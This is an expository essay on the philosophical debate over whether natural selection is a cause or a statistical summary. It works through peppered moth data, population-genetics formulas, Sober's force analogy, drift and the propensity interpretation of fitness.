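# Is natural selection a cause or a statistical summary? The causalist and statisticalist interpretations

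## What causalists and statisticalists disagree about

Natural selection is the spread through a population of heritable traits that help their bearers to survive and reproduce. Biologists have long agreed that this happens, but philosophers of biology disagree about what the word "selection" refers to. Causalists think selection is a cause of change in populations. Statisticalists think that births, deaths and reproduction cause all of the change, and that selection is a statistical summary of the result.

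The peppered moth, *Biston betularia*, is a useful example. It has a pale speckled form and a dark one, and it rests by day on bark, where birds hunt it. Lichen hides the pale moths on clean trees. In industrial Britain, pollution killed the lichen and soot coated the bark, and the dark form spread while the pale one declined. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* recounts that in the 1950s the biologist Bernard Kettlewell found strong selection against pale moths in polluted woods and against dark moths in clean ones. After the Clean Air Acts of that decade, the lichen and the pale moths recovered.

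Critics distrusted the early experiments, which often put moths at unnaturally high densities on tree trunks, where some argued they seldom rest. The geneticist Michael Majerus therefore ran a much larger test, releasing 4,864 moths over six years at low densities in an unpolluted garden near Cambridge. He died before publishing it, and Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed his data in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. Four hours after sunrise, 29% of the dark moths (100 of 342) had disappeared, compared with 21% of the pale ones (963 of 4,522). Majerus saw birds eat about a quarter of the missing moths. Cook and colleagues estimate that a dark moth's chance of surviving the day was 91% of a pale moth's, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. Between 2001 and 2007, the dark form's share of the local population fell from 12% to 1%.

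Suppose someone had a complete record of those years, showing what happened to every moth, including what ate it, if anything did, how many eggs it left and what colour its offspring were. The record would list many causes, many of them involving camouflage, and the share of dark moths in each year could be calculated from it. Causalists and statisticalists disagree about whether natural selection affected that share, over and above the births and deaths in the record. Causalists say that it did. They mean that the fact that some moths were harder to see than others caused the share to change, and that "selection" is the right name for this. They don't mean that selection was an additional event. Statisticalists say that the record already contains every cause there was.

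### Frequencies, fitness and drift

Selection needs heritable variation, here in colour, meaning that offspring tend to resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. The forms must also differ in how well they survive and reproduce. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out roughly these conditions in 1970. Philosophers have since found exceptions, but in ordinary cases the conditions are enough to change a trait frequency, the share of a population that has a given heritable trait.

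An organism's fitness is its propensity to survive and reproduce in its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares this disposition to fragility, since a fragile glass may never break and a fit moth may die without offspring. Defining fitness as a propensity answers an old objection that the theory is empty, because "the fittest survive" would be true by definition if "the fittest" simply meant "those that survived". Biologists also speak of the fitness of a trait, meaning the expected growth rate of a trait type relative to its rivals. How trait fitness relates to the fitness of organisms is disputed. The formula below uses trait fitness.

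Let p be the share of dark moths in one generation and q the share of pale ones, so that p + q = 1. Write w_A for the fitness of the dark form and w_B for that of the pale form. The expected share of dark moths in the next generation is

p' = p·w_A / w̄, where w̄ = p·w_A + q·w_B.

The denominator is the average fitness in the population. A type with above-average fitness grows in share, and a type with below-average fitness shrinks.

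In a hypothetical population of 1,000 moths on sooty trees, 100 are dark. Each form breeds true, and dark moths leave 3 surviving offspring on average while pale moths leave 2. Mean fitness is then w̄ = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1, and the frequency of dark moths in the next generation is p' = 0.1 × 3 / 2.1, or about 0.143. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, since 300 of the 2,100 are dark. After five more generations at these rates, 56% of the moths are dark.

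An advantage of 3 to 2 is large but realistic. It puts the pale form's fitness a third below the dark form's. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* reports that J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, estimated a shortfall of 0.332 for the period when dark moths were spreading. When dark moths later declined, their fitness disadvantage averaged 0.113 across 26 British sites.

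Real moths carry two copies of the colour gene, and the version for dark colour is dominant, so one copy is enough to make a moth dark. The equation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* therefore tracks the share of gene versions and gives a separate fitness to moths with two dark versions (w_D), one (w_H) or none (w_R):

p' = (w_D·p² + w_H·p·q) / w̄.

This is the old formula in a different form. Factoring p out of the numerator leaves w_D·p + w_H·q, which is the fitness of the moth carrying a dark version, averaged over all copies of that version. This average takes the place of w_A.

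All this yields an expectation, and finite populations depart from expectations. The usual way to model the departure is to treat the next generation as a random sample. Imagine a vast pool of potential offspring of which a share p' is dark, and draw N moths from it. The chance of drawing exactly i dark ones is

N! / (i!·(N − i)!) · p'^i · (1 − p')^(N − i).

With p' at 0.143 and N at 2,100, the dark share will fall between about 12.8% and 15.8% about 95% of the time. With N at 21, the expected number of dark moths is 3, but there is about a 41% chance of drawing two or fewer, in which case the dark form becomes less common despite its 3-to-2 advantage. About 4% of the time, it dies out immediately. Drift is change in trait frequencies that fitness differences do not predict. When the two forms have equal fitness, the formula gives p' = p, so any change is drift. Some philosophers hold that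 drift is also a process that causes such changes. Others think the word refers only to the difference between what the fitnesses predict and what happens.

### From the struggle for existence to equations

Darwin wrote about organisms and used no such formulas. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave long-legged young. More animals are born than can live, so they struggle for existence, and small heritable advantages add up. The causes here are easy to see, and they all act on particular animals.

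Darwin could not say how much a population would change, or how fast. He had a weak theory of inheritance and only the beginnings of statistics to work with, as Pence points out in *The Causal Structure of Natural Selection* (2021). Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas promised a better theory of inheritance, but they gave the ratios of offspring from a single type of mating, and it was far from obvious how to apply these to a wild population under selection. By the early twentieth century, biologists understood that the change in a trait's frequency depends not only on which organisms survive and reproduce, but also on how inheritance works, the ages at which organisms breed, mutation, migration, and whether the population is growing.

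Ronald Fisher, Sewall Wright and Haldane built the mathematics that takes these things into account. Haldane's 1924 paper contained one of the first measurements of selection on a single gene in the wild, in the peppered moth. Fisher's method was the most abstract. He treated genes in a population much as physicists treat the molecules of a gas, ignoring what happens to each one and calculating averages over very large numbers. A population model in this tradition calculates expected frequencies from trait fitnesses and a few other parameters. It has no variables for birds or bark, and the fitness values, as the philosopher Elliott Sober put it, "may just as well have dropped out of the sky".

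As early as 1961, the philosopher Marjorie Grene doubted that Fisher's equations were a more exact version of Darwin's theory, although the two theories share a name and a textbook reader could easily think so. She separated Darwinian selection, which is causal and depends on the environment, from what she called "genetical selection", which she thought purely statistical. Her distinction anticipates the later dispute, which is largely about whether anything causal remains when selection is described by changes in frequencies rather than by what happens to individual organisms.

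### The two positions

Causalism is the view that natural selection is a cause of change in populations. Many causalists say the same of drift. One argument for the view is that biologists seem to need causal facts to say what selection is. A dark form of a moth might spread because birds overlook it, because the gene for dark colour sits close to a gene for resisting disease, or through luck, and the annual counts could be the same in all three cases. Only in the first case has dark colour spread because of what it does for the moth, which Sober calls selection *for* dark colour. A definition of selection that leaves out causes loses this distinction or has to recover it some other way.

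The other consideration is that changes in frequency appear to depend on variation in fitness, which is a feature of the population that no single individual has. A dark moth's camouflage may save its life, but if every moth in the population is equally dark, it cannot change the frequency of dark colour. In the formula, p' differs from p only when both forms are present and w_A differs from w_B. Millstein (2013), in *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity*, defends a strong version of this view, on which populations behave as interacting objects and selection produces its effects at the population level. Not every causalist agrees. *Evolution is About Populations, But Its Causes are About Individuals* (2019) lists Frédéric Bouchard, Alex Rosenberg, Stuart Glennan and Jun Otsuka among those who locate the causes in individuals, and Christopher Stephens, Kenneth Reisman, Patrick Forber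 and Roberta Millstein among those who locate them in populations.

Statisticalists hold that selection and drift, in the sense used in population models, are statistical features of many births, deaths and reproductions, not causes. In the earlier example, 300 of 2,100 moths are dark. Once those moths exist, the dark form's share is 14.3%, and nothing further has to happen to produce that share. Causes acted on individual moths, and the frequency follows by arithmetic. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, describe selection as "the mathematical aggregate of growth taking place at different rates". Pence, himself a causalist, explains the idea with the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The index is useful to people who follow the stock market, but it is a summary they chose to compute, and the trading takes place among individual buyers and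 sellers.

Statisticalists insist that natural selection is explanatory even though they see it as a statistical summary. In *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) reduce the position to three claims: population models cite statistical properties of trait types, they explain changes in the distribution of traits, and they do not cite the causes of those changes. To explain why dark moths spread around Birmingham, they say, it may be enough to observe that birds ate fewer of them, without using a population model. But that explanation covers only Birmingham. It does not show what would have happened if the births and deaths had gone slightly differently, or what the moths have in common with the grey squirrels of North America, among which a dark form has also increased. A population model can show both because it leaves out whatever caused the growth rates to differ.

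That commits statisticalists to the view that events in the world can be explained without naming causes, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Causalists must explain how a population's variation in fitness can be a cause in its own right when each death and each birth already has its own sufficient cause.

### What neither side denies

The statisticalist claim that selection is not a cause is much narrower than an attack on Darwin. Statisticalists accept that organisms survive and reproduce differently because of their own capacities. They call this Darwinian selection and regard it as entirely causal. They agree that soot and camouflage determined which moths lived, and that every evolutionary change involves causal events. Walsh and colleagues even say that the debate, properly understood, is only about how to interpret population models. Causalists do not believe that selection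 could change a population without changing any of its births or deaths. Both sides would put the same fitnesses into the formula and expect the same share of dark moths next year. They also agree that the formula helps to explain the share, but disagree about whether it does so by describing a cause.

Writers differ on how much else is at stake. Pence finds at least five clusters of questions under the one label, from the definitions of selection and drift to the nature of explanation, and suspects that the parties have often talked past each other. This seems right, since someone could coherently hold that selection is causal and drift is not, or that population models describe causes but those causes all lie in individuals.

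### The course of the debate

The classic statement of causalism is Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984), which treats selection as one of several forces acting on a population, by analogy with Newtonian mechanics. Two papers challenged this view in 2002, one by Matthen and Ariew and the other, "The Trials of Life", by Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew. The first replies came in 2004, from Stephens and from Bouchard and Rosenberg, followed by Reisman and Forber in 2005 and Millstein in 2006. The statisticalists restated their view in 2017, partly because they thought critics had misread it. In 2021 Pence reported a general sense that the debate had stagnated and proposed to make progress by diagramming the causal structure each side has in mind. Work continues on related questions, including whether selection counts as a mechanism, which Villegas addressed in 2024.

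## Selection as a force

Biology textbooks often call selection, mutation, migration and drift the forces of evolution. Sober took the phrase more seriously than most biologists do, and in *The Nature of Selection* he compared these forces with those of Newtonian mechanics part by part. If the comparison is sound, it supports causalism, because a Newtonian force is one of the clearest examples of a cause in physics.

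Under the zero-force law of mechanics, a body on which no net force acts stays at rest or moves at constant speed in a straight line. Sober treats the Hardy–Weinberg law as its counterpart in evolutionary theory. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a, with shares p and q. If organisms mate at random and nothing else disturbs the population, a share p² of the offspring will carry two copies of A, 2pq one of each, and q² two copies of a, and these proportions will stay the same from then on. Other proportions are evidence that some force is at work.

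It is not obvious what has to stay constant when no force acts. Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, imagines 400 organisms (100 AA, 200 Aa and 100 aa) that mate only with their own type and leave two offspring per pair. The AA and aa pairs have only offspring of their own type. The offspring of the Aa pairs are a quarter AA, half Aa and a quarter aa, so the next generation has 150 AA, 100 Aa and 150 aa. The frequencies of the genotypes (the pairs of gene versions that organisms carry) have changed, although A and a each still make up half of all the copies. Choosing mates by type is therefore a force if the law is about genotypes, but not if it is about gene versions. Matthen and Ariew think that stating the law in terms of gene versions is the most general way to express what Sober wanted.

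A source law describes the force that a particular physical situation produces, as the law of gravitation does for two masses at a distance. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) offers Fisher's theory of the sex ratio as a biological example. If 600 males and 400 females together produce 1,200 young, the average male has two offspring and the average female has three, because each offspring has one father and one mother. If mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, parents who produce only daughters can expect more grandchildren than parents who produce only sons, so there is selection for producing daughters. Sober thinks that models like this one, stated carefully, are true a priori, unlike the law of gravitation. They still support claims about what would happen in other circumstances, and he thinks that whether to call them laws is mostly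 a matter of terminology.

Sober calls Newton's second law, F = ma, a consequence law. It gives the change that a force produces, whatever the source of the force. Equations such as p' = p·w_A / w̄ are consequence laws in population genetics.

Finally, on Sober's picture, evolutionary forces add together as physical forces do. In the hypothetical moth population described earlier, selection raised the share of dark moths from 10% to 14.3% in one generation. If pale immigrants then arrive and make up 30% of the population, the dark share becomes 0.7 × 14.3%, which is 10% again. Sober would say the population stays the same because the forces of selection and migration cancel, like the forces on a book resting on a table.

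### Selection for and selection of

If selection is a force, we should be able to say which traits it favours. This is hard because traits occur together. Sober (1984), in *Force and disposition in evolutionary theory*, illustrates the problem with his son's toy, a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the cylinder sorts them by size into levels, with the smallest at the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are black.

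The toy selects *for* small balls, because their size lets them through the holes. It does not select for black balls, but there is selection *of* black balls, because they end up at the bottom. In Sober's words, "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects." Similarly, if a gene for dark colour spreads only because it sits beside a gene for disease resistance, there is selection of dark colour but not selection for it.

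Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked this distinction in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. If every animal that does one does the other, they argued, only intentions like a breeder's or laws about selection could make it true that selection favoured the pumping and not the thumping. Selection has no intentions, and they thought that no such laws exist, because whether a trait helps an organism depends so heavily on context.

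Sober replies that dependence on context does not rule out laws. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and every star, and the law of gravitation just has to include each of them. He adds that "selection for" is an ordinary causal notion. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Biologists can investigate this as they do other causes. They could muffle the sound of an animal's heart without stopping it from pumping, or take two genes that always occur together and disable first one and then the other.

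Sober has the stronger argument here, but it supports causalism less than it may seem to. His definition is about what a trait does for the organisms that have it, and statisticalists accept that kind of causation, which they call Darwinian selection. They can say that each ball in the toy fell because of its size, and that the sorted arrangement is the sum of those falls. The force analogy implies something stronger, that selection acts on the population.

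### Change without a force

Matthen and Ariew's first complaint is that populations change even when nothing that looks like a force is acting on them. Suppose ten organisms carry 20 copies of a gene between them, half A and half a, the two versions are equally good, and there is no mutation or migration. If the 20 copies in the next generation are a random sample, the chance that exactly ten are A again is about 18%, so the frequency changes about 82% of the time. If this goes on long enough, one version replaces the other. The Hardy–Weinberg law rules out such changes only by assuming an infinitely large population.

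Sober counts drift as a force alongside selection. Matthen and Ariew object that drift, unlike a force, has no predictable direction. They regard it as sampling error, comparable to a run of heads from a fair coin.

Stephens answered in 2004 that drift does have a direction, because it removes variation. The chance that two copies drawn at random with replacement from the population are different versions is 2pq, or 0.5 in the example. With 20 copies, drift lowers the expected value of this chance by a twentieth in each generation, to 0.475 and then to about 0.451. With 2,000 copies, the expected value falls by only one part in 2,000 per generation. So drift has a size, which depends on the population's size, and a tendency towards uniformity. This is a good reply to the claim that drift has no direction. But it doesn't show that drift can be added to selection as one arrow is added to another,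 because a tendency towards uniformity doesn't determine whether A will become more or less common.

Pence (2016), in *Is Genetic Drift a Force?*, offers another defense of drift, arguing that it can count as a force even though it lacks a direction. Physics offers some support, since physicists often describe a pollen grain jittering in water by adding a randomly varying force to its equation of motion. But a statisticalist can respond that water molecules hit the grain, and that "Brownian motion" is a name for the result.

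The philosopher of biology Robert Brandon rejected the view that drift is a force but kept the view that selection is one. In "The Principle of Drift" (2006), he argued that evolving populations drift by default. A population at equilibrium will tend to move away from it unless a force holds it there. General relativity made a similar change to Newton's physics. Newton treated gravity as a force that pulls on a falling body, but in Einstein's theory, free fall is how bodies move when no force acts on them.

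Under Brandon's principle, a change in frequency is evidence of a force only if drift would be unlikely to produce it, whereas under the Hardy–Weinberg law any change requires a force. Geneticists test for selection in a way similar to Brandon's, by comparing their data with a model in which the gene versions make no difference to fitness. Matthen and Ariew's first complaint is therefore a much stronger objection to Sober's choice of zero-force law than to the idea that selection is a force.

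Brandon and the palaeontologist Daniel McShea later proposed a broader version, the "zero-force evolutionary law". It holds that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity tend to increase in the absence of constraint. Drift makes the members of one population more alike but separate populations less alike, since different gene versions take over in each. In *Biology's First Law*, his review of their book, Matthen objects that the law is clearly false without the words "in the absence of constraint" and empirically unproven with them. Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), including Sober, propose a rival law on which diversity and complexity do not change when there are no evolutionary causes. The disagreement is partly about whether drift should count as one of those causes, so it is hard to see how observation alone could settle it.

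### Selection by itself

Matthen and Ariew doubt that selection could ever act alone, as gravity can on an uncharged particle in a vacuum. Selection needs organisms that develop and pass on their traits somehow, so it would have nothing to work on if all the genetic and developmental constraints said to oppose it were gone. Biologists sometimes suggest that these constraints could in principle be removed when they say that selection would produce the best possible organism if the constraints did not oppose it.

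Their example is blending inheritance, the system Darwin assumed, in which offspring are intermediate between their parents. If parents pair at random and each offspring is exactly halfway between them, the variance of a trait halves in every generation, and after ten generations less than a thousandth of it is left. Fisher showed that blending removes the variation selection needs, so large changes become almost impossible without an implausible rate of mutation. On the force picture, blending would be an opposing force, and one would expect it only to slow evolution down. Mendelian inheritance preserves the variation because it passes genes on intact.

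Velasco and Hitchcock (2014), in *Evolutionary and Newtonian Forces*, reply that critics of the analogy have misunderstood Newtonian forces. Friction cannot act by itself either. The friction on a sliding block is roughly μN, where N is the force pressing the block against the surface and μ depends on the two materials, so there is no friction unless another force presses them together. Velasco and Hitchcock conclude that selection is more like friction, or the pull of a spring, than like gravity.

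This shows that a force need not be able to act alone. A statisticalist might still object that the comparison is too generous, because we can measure the friction on a block as a fifth of the block's weight, but nobody can say that selection supplied four-fifths of the human thumb and inheritance the rest.

### Adding up advantages

That difficulty also arises within selection, where Matthen and Ariew can find no common unit for different advantages. Gravity, electric attraction and the push of a hand have different physical sources, but they are all measured in newtons and can therefore be added. A force of 3 newtons eastward and one of 4 newtons northward combine into a force of 5 newtons in a direction between the two. Advantages are harder to combine. One animal may have keen eyesight, another may take good care of its young, and a third may resist malaria while being weak but quick.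 Theories of the sex ratio compare ways of dividing offspring between sons and daughters, but they give no way to combine the advantage of a good sex ratio with the disadvantage of a poor strategy of parental care.

The obvious unit is offspring, and biologists do count how many young the quick, weak, malaria-resistant animals leave. Matthen and Ariew accept this, but they say the count measures the total without showing how the parts combine. Suppose that ordinary animals leave 2 young on average, that keen eyesight or speed alone raises this to 2.4, and that having both raises it to 4, because an animal that sees a predator early gains far more if it can outrun it. The two separate gains add up to 0.8, but the actual gain is 2, and there is no fact about how much of the remaining 1.2 is due to eyesight.

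This argument seems to be the strongest, although it establishes less than its proponents want. In some cases advantages do approximately add or multiply, and whether they do is an empirical matter. Fitness has to be estimated from its effects, but that is not peculiar to biology. Engineers usually find the coefficient of friction between two materials by sliding one over the other, and they would have trouble calculating it from the chemistry. But there is no general rule for combining advantages as there is for forces, and Sober's comparison requires one.

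### The case of heterozygote advantage

Both sides have tested the analogy against cases in which heterozygotes are the fittest. A heterozygote carries two different versions of a gene, while a homozygote carries two copies of the same version. For example, people with two copies of the sickle-cell version of a haemoglobin gene have a serious anaemia. Carriers, who have one copy, mostly avoid the anaemia and are more resistant to malaria than people with none.

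Suppose that in a malarial region people with no sickle copies have 90% of a carrier's chance of surviving to reproduce, and people with two copies have 20%. The sickle version then settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or one ninth, of all copies of the gene. Of every 1,000 people conceived, about 790 have no sickle copies, 198 have one and 12 have two. If all the carriers survive, so do about 711 of the people with no copies and 2 of those with two, and the carriers' share rises from 19.8% to 21.7%. When the survivors mate at random, the carriers' share falls back to 19.8% among their children, and another 12 in every 1,000 inherit the disease.

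Sober interprets heterozygote advantage as the sum of two forces, selection and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Differences in survival raise the share of heterozygotes and mating lowers it again, so the population's genetic makeup stays the same, just as an oil drop can hang motionless between gravity and an electric field.

Matthen and Ariew object to this with a more extreme case, in which nearly all homozygotes die at conception. If the organisms reproduced asexually, heterozygotes would soon make up the whole population and the deaths would stop. Under blending inheritance, the population would settle on some viable intermediate type. Under Mendelian inheritance, heterozygotes mating with each other keep producing homozygotes, so about half of all conceptions fail in every generation. On their reading, the equilibrium is the aggregate of all these matings and deaths,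 and it contains no pair of matched forces that could be switched off separately.

That seems half right. Giving all three genotypes the same fitness removes selection, and the Hardy–Weinberg proportions follow. Inheritance cannot be removed in the same way, because without it an advantage in one generation would not carry over to the next. Asexual reproduction is a different system of inheritance, so a comparison with it does not show what selection does alone. Sober's reading also overlooks that the Hardy–Weinberg law already assumes Mendelian inheritance and random mating. If they are part of the force-free state, they can hardly also be a force that balances selection.

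A causalist could do better by finding both of the opposing forces within selection. Malaria favours the sickle version and anaemia works against it. Suppose the sickle version's share starts at one ninth, or 11.11%. If the anaemia were harmless, so that people with two copies did as well as carriers, the share would rise by 0.95 percentage points in a generation. If the anaemia were harmful but there were no malaria, so that people with no copies did as well as carriers, the share would fall by 0.89 points. With both in place, it does not change. Malaria and anaemia therefore look very like two forces in balance, either of which can be removed separately.

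However, the two changes don't quite cancel: a difference of 0.07 points remains because each calculation divides by a different average fitness. Matthen and Ariew require exact cancellation for the analogy to hold. In mechanics, adding the forces and then calculating the acceleration gives the same answer as calculating an acceleration for each force and then adding those.

But this is true in mechanics only at an instant. Suppose two masses attract a particle, and after ten seconds it is ten metres south of where it would otherwise have been. Velasco and Hitchcock point out that in general the ten metres can't be divided between the masses, because each mass changes the particle's position and so changes the pull of the other. A generation, like the ten seconds, is a stretch of time. If malaria and anaemia contribute independently to growth rates, their contributions to the instantaneous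 change in frequency add exactly. The leftover 0.07 points are therefore weak evidence against the analogy. The assumption that the contributions are independent matters more, and it often fails, as the example of eyesight and speed showed.

### Forces and causes

Writers often treat "selection is a force" and "selection is a cause" as the same claim. In *Natural Selection and the Nature of Statistical Explanations*, Deulofeu Batllori (2023) describes a widespread view on which selection is one of the forces that propel populations, and is "thus" a population-level causal process. Lewens, who co-wrote one of the founding statisticalist papers, has rightly insisted that whether selection is a force and whether it is a cause are separate questions.

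Many causes are not forces. A spark that starts a fire in a dry barn causes the fire, even though it needed oxygen and straw to do so, nobody can say what fraction of the fire it was responsible for, and there is no common unit for adding sparks to straw. Matthen and Ariew describe an eighteen-year-old man who crashes his car at night, in the rain, after three pints of beer. They deny that his age, the weather and the drink are separable influences on the crash, which is plausible, but it would be odd to conclude that the drink didn't cause it.

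The statisticalists' arguments could all succeed against the force analogy without refuting causalism. Selection may be unable to act without a system of inheritance, and its share in an outcome may have no definite size, but the same is true of a spark that starts a fire in the presence of oxygen, and the spark is still a cause. Some causalists have dropped the analogy. Reisman and Forber, for example, base their case on experiments that manipulate populations, which does not require selection to behave like a vector. Statisticalists need a separate argument to show that selection is not a cause of any kind, and they argue that births, deaths and reproduction already do all the causing.

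Causalists who keep the force analogy can answer most objections by pointing to a Newtonian force that also lacks the feature selection is said to be missing. Friction, for example, cannot act alone. But they risk relaxing the requirements so far that nearly every cause qualifies as a force, in which case calling selection a force adds nothing to calling it a cause.

A successful analogy would not prove that selection is a cause, either. Friction arises from attractions between the molecules of two surfaces. Someone who thinks that only these attractions are causes, and that "friction" merely summarizes them, can agree with Velasco and Hitchcock that selection is like friction and take this as support for statisticalism. Desmond, who thinks selection is causal, compares it to an entropic force, which arises from a system's statistical tendency to move towards states of higher entropy. A stretched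 rubber band, for example, pulls back largely because there are far more ways for its long molecules to be crumpled than straight. Matthen and Ariew also think that statistical thermodynamics is the closest parallel in physics to natural selection, but they conclude from it that selection is not a cause.

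## The fitness of organisms and the fitness of traits

Causalists can give up the comparison with forces and still say that differences in fitness cause populations to change. But biologists use "fitness" both for how well an organism suits its environment and for a number in an equation. Sober (2001) calls it "both an ecological descriptor and a mathematical predictor". Statisticalists argue that the number is not the kind of thing that could cause anything.

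The usual account of an organism's fitness is the propensity interpretation, which Robert Brandon proposed in 1978 and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979. Michael Scriven gave its standard example twenty years earlier. Two identical twins live in the same place. One dies in an accident before it has any young, and the other survives and has some. If the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky, fitness can't be the number of offspring an organism actually has. Brandon, Mills and Beatty took fitness to be a probabilistic disposition. An organism's body and surroundings give it a certain chance of leaving no offspring, a certain chance of leaving one, and so on.

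They originally measured this disposition by the expected number of offspring. *Much Ado about 'N'othing*, an article forthcoming in The Journal of Philosophy, gives the example of a wildebeest with a 0.3 chance of having no young, 0.2 of having one, 0.3 of having two and 0.2 of having three. Its fitness is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, although the number of young it actually has must be a whole number.

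Mills and Beatty defined the fitness of a trait as the average fitness of the organisms that have it, but statisticalists reject this definition. If it is correct, causalists can easily interpret population models. The trait fitness w_A in p' = p·w_A / w̄ would be the average of individual moths' dispositions to survive and reproduce, and both sides agree that those dispositions are causal.

### Four moths, two populations

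In "The Trials of Life", Walsh, Lewens and Ariew used a pair of model populations to show that organisms can differ in fitness when traits do not. To illustrate this, suppose that a population has four moths that breed true, and that two of them have three expected offspring each while the other two have one each. In the sorted population below, both of the fitter moths are dark, while in the mixed population, one is dark and the other is pale.

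| | Expected young | Colour in sorted population | Colour in mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth 1 | 3 | dark | dark |
| Moth 2 | 3 | dark | pale |
| Moth 3 | 1 | pale | dark |
| Moth 4 | 1 | pale | pale |
| **Average for dark moths** | | 3 | 2 |
| **Average for pale moths** | | 1 | 2 |
| **Expected dark share of young** | | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The moths vary in fitness by the same amount in both populations, but dark colour spreads only in the sorted one. Variation in the fitness of organisms is therefore not enough to change the frequency of a given trait. Moth 1's lineage grows faster than moth 3's in both populations, so we can't tell from this difference whether dark colour will spread. Walsh and colleagues conclude that biologists need one kind of model for the growth of lineages and another for the growth of traits.

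Selection still occurs in the mixed population, however. Moths 1 and 2 must have some advantage other than their colour. If this is a heritable resistance to a parasite, resistance spreads from 50% of the population to 75%, and a biologist who sorted the moths by resistance would see the change. The table also doesn't show that trait fitness is independent of the fitness of organisms, since its trait fitnesses are averages of the kind Mills and Beatty had in mind.

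It also leaves the causal question open. A causalist can attribute the spread of dark colour to the difference in average fitness between dark and pale moths, and a statisticalist can point out that the same eight births occur in both populations and only the parents' colours differ.

### Is trait fitness an average?

The average number of offspring can give the wrong prediction when organisms reproduce at different ages. Suppose there are two types of asexual insect, and each insect leaves two young and then dies, but early breeders do this after one year and late breeders after two. If there are 100 of each type to start with, there will be 400 early breeders and 200 late breeders two years later. The early type has gone from half of the population to two-thirds, although both types average two offspring.

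Early breeding is an advantage only if the population is growing. If every insect leaves one offspring, there are still 100 of each type after two years. If only half of them leave one and the rest leave none, 25 early breeders and 50 late breeders remain after two years, so the late type's share has grown. The two types have the same average number of offspring in each of these cases, so the average predicts no change in their proportions.

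Variation from year to year causes a different problem. Suppose type A leaves two offspring per parent every year, while type B leaves one in bad years and three in good years, with good and bad years equally likely. Each organism's expected number of offspring is two. But if the types start equally common, B's share after one year will be either one third or three fifths, which average 46.7%. After ten years, B will outnumber A only if at least seven of the years were good, which has a probability of about 17%.

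Many philosophers concluded that variance lowers fitness, and in 1990 Brandon revised his definition to subtract some function of the variance from the expected number of offspring. *Much Ado about 'N'othing* argues that this conclusion rests on an unfair comparison. When a population grows by multiplication, its growth should be averaged with the geometric mean. The geometric mean of 1 and 3 is the square root of their product, about 1.73, which is less than type A's 2. A fair rival to type A would leave one or four young per parent, since the geometric mean of 1 and 4 is 2. After one good year and one bad year, both types would have multiplied by four. Work by the biologist John Gillespie in the 1970s had seemed to imply that fitness also depends on population size, which the article denies.

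The arithmetic is right. If the rival type starts at half of the population, its expected share next year is still a half. But whether variance matters depends on which average one holds constant. Keeping the geometric mean at 2 required raising the expected number of offspring from 2 to 2.5. The article also agrees that A is fitter than the original B, even though the expected number of offspring is 2 for an organism of either type. So the average of expected offspring numbers fails as a measure of trait fitness, whether or not variance is the reason.

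This doesn't refute the propensity interpretation, because an organism's dispositions include when it is likely to have young and how well those young will reproduce, as well as how many it is likely to have. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed in 2013 to measure an organism's fitness by, roughly, the expected size of its population of descendants as the number of generations goes to infinity. This measure accounts for timing and for organisms with many children but sterile grandchildren. Critics doubt whether real populations often meet the mathematical conditions it requires.

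In *The Conceptual Foundation of the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Mayne thinks that no single formula is needed. He reduces the interpretation to the claim that fitness is an objectively probabilistic causal disposition towards reproductive success, and he lets biologists relate the success of organisms to that of traits in whatever way suits the case. This seems reasonable. An engineer may need several measures of a bridge's strength, and we still treat strength as a property of the bridge. But it means that causalists can no longer derive a trait's fitness just by averaging the fitness of the organisms that have it.

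### The claim that trait fitness is primitive

Walsh and colleagues admit that such counterexamples are not enough for their purposes. The ages at which organisms breed, population size and growth rate all depend on what individual organisms do. Trait fitness could therefore still supervene on the properties of organisms, meaning that it could not differ unless those properties did.

They deny that it does. They call trait fitness primitive, meaning that we cannot define it in terms of anything else, including the causal properties of organisms. They contrast it with the pressure of a gas, which physicists can define as the force the molecules exert per unit area.

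Walsh and colleagues argue that a population model describes an idealized population and gives a probability to each of many possible histories. An actual population is like a sample from those possibilities, and different sources can produce matching samples. A fair coin lands heads exactly five times in ten tosses about 24.6% of the time, and a coin with a 60% chance of heads does so about 20.1% of the time. Someone who saw only the five heads and five tails could not tell which coin had produced them. Walsh and colleagues say that two populations could similarly have an identical arrangement of individual-level causal properties but differ in their trait fitnesses.

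The coin example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The fair coin and the biased one have matching records, but either they differ physically or someone tosses them differently. For the argument to work, the two populations must match in their causes as well as their results.

Moths on two islands could provide such a case. On both islands, dark and pale moths leave two young each in a normal year. An infection from the mainland reaches the first island every other year, on average, and the second island one year in ten. When it reaches an island, pale moths there leave only one young that year. This year it has reached neither island, and each moth on one has a matching moth on the other. But a model that covers many years will give the pale type a yearly growth rate of about 1.41 on the first island and 1.87 on the second, compared with 2 for the dark type on both.

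So trait fitness can differ even when the organisms and their present circumstances are the same. But the islands still differ physically, because one gets more infections from the mainland, and we could define the pale type's fitness in terms of both the moths and the pattern of infection. Someone has to choose whether the model covers this year or the next fifty, and facts about the moths don't determine that choice. Once it is made, the moths and the pattern of infection determine the fitnesses. The argument shows that trait fitness depends on more than the actual organisms, but not that it is primitive.

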